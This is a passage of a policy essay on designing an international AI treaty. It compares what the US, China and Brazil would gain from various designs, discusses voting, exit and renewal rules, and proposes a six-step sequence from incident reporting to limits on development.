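Some campaigners want narrower bans. AI Red Lines, a public appeal, urged governments to agree on enforceable prohibitions by the end of 2026, but with less than a month left they have not done so. Support inside the industry has grown. In July 2026 over 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to prepare for international coordination on the pace of automated AI research, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank.

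### What three states would gain and give up

Brazil stands in for Latin America here, although a smaller country would have less computing power to inspect and less influence over the terms.

| Design | United States | China | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting | Earlier warnings, but it reveals its companies' failures | Warnings about American systems, but it has to admit its own accidents | Warnings it does not get now, at little cost |
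| Recognition of tests | Fewer repeat tests for its companies, but it has to trust some foreign laboratories | Easier exports, but outsiders examine its models | Saves scarce specialists, but has less control over methods |
| Verification body | Assurance about China, with inspectors close to trade secrets | Assurance about a much larger rival, with inspectors in sensitive sites | A role in inspections, and visits to its own large data centres |
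| Access for safeguards | More customers abroad, but less freedom to cut them off | Better chips if it is admitted, a stronger rival bloc if not | Computing power, but more dependence on suppliers |
| Opt-in agreements | Can choose what to join, but cannot block the rest | Same choice, but its Shanghai organization faces competition | Can join what it can afford, but may inherit others' rules |
| Limits on development | Protection from rivals' systems, but it gives up its lead | An end to a race it may lose, but its disadvantage could become permanent | Less danger for little lost industry, but no seat on the council |

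Even the last design would affect Latin America directly. Mexico's planned supercomputer would presumably contain far more than 16 advanced chips, so it would need international monitoring.

### Rules for deciding, leaving and renewing

Consensus protects governments from rules they dislike, but it becomes harder to reach as membership grows. If each member independently had a 95 per cent chance of accepting a proposal, the chance that all would accept it would be about 60 per cent with ten members and about one in 20,000 with 193. These figures are only illustrative, because real governments influence one another.

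When a decision needs only a qualified majority, such as two-thirds, no single member can block it. The Montreal Protocol allows two-thirds of its members, including majorities of both rich and developing countries, to speed up the phase-out of a chemical already on its list. The change then binds every member. In practice, members have settled such changes by consensus, perhaps because each knows it could lose a vote.

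The United States and China would not let other countries outvote them on how much AI they may build. An AI treaty could require both countries' consent to change its main limits and let a two-thirds majority settle technical methods and budgets. The treaty also needs a fallback procedure for appointments, so that nobody can disable its inspectorate by leaving seats empty.

Exit clauses involve a similar compromise. Notice periods range from three months under the Biological Weapons Convention to a year under the Paris Agreement. Finke recommends four months for an AI treaty, because a country outside it could build a large data centre in about that time and members might need to respond. Four months is shorter than most notice periods in a study of 86 agreements, but longer than METR's latest doubling time for the length of task AI can handle. A member that secretly prepared to leave could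 gain a large lead before the others reacted, so a short notice period should come with inspections until the last day.

Finke proposes a five-year treaty, during which a new organization would work out when members could safely relax the limits. If members could not agree on the organization's conditions, they could extend the treaty for two years or end it. A fixed term makes joining less frightening, but companies could spend the last year preparing to race, and any government could end the treaty by refusing an extension. The Non-Proliferation Treaty had a better rule, which let a majority of its members decide after 25 years how long to extend it. In 1995 they made it permanent.

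### A feasible order of steps

Cheaper steps could come first, but research on verification has to start immediately because the hardware takes years to develop. Several meetings in 2027 offer opportunities for cooperation, including the UN AI dialogue on 3 and 4 May and the Geneva summit in June. According to Stanciuc, British prime minister Andy Burnham also wants to broker a global AI agreement during the UK's G20 presidency.

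1. **Agree on a common incident report.** This depends on national laws that make developers report to their own governments, which would otherwise have little to share.
2. **Define the emergencies that the US–China channel covers.** Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) proposes that the two governments establish a way to define urgent safety concerns. The channel will be useful only if both sides keep answering during disputes over Taiwan or chips.
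3. **Recognize one another's tests, starting with the simplest.** Laboratories first have to get the same result from the same model. Latin American laboratories also need a way into the network, directly or through a regional institute.
4. **Try out inspections at volunteer data centres and begin a register of new chips.** The Institute for Progress recommends that the US–China dialogue prepare verification measures and that national AI institutes build the skills. The trial depends on engineers from both countries trying to defeat the equipment and failing. Other states could help run it. Lowy Institute's *AI needs trust* (2026) suggests that Australia could provide verification, and Argentina and Brazil have decades of relevant experience.
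5. **Offer computing power in return for safeguards.** This requires money from richer members and a binding promise that suppliers will not cut off access without notice.
6. **Limit the most dangerous development.** Washington and Beijing would both have to fear an unrestrained race more than they hoped to win it. Each would also need evidence from the trial inspections that it could detect cheating by the other in time to respond.
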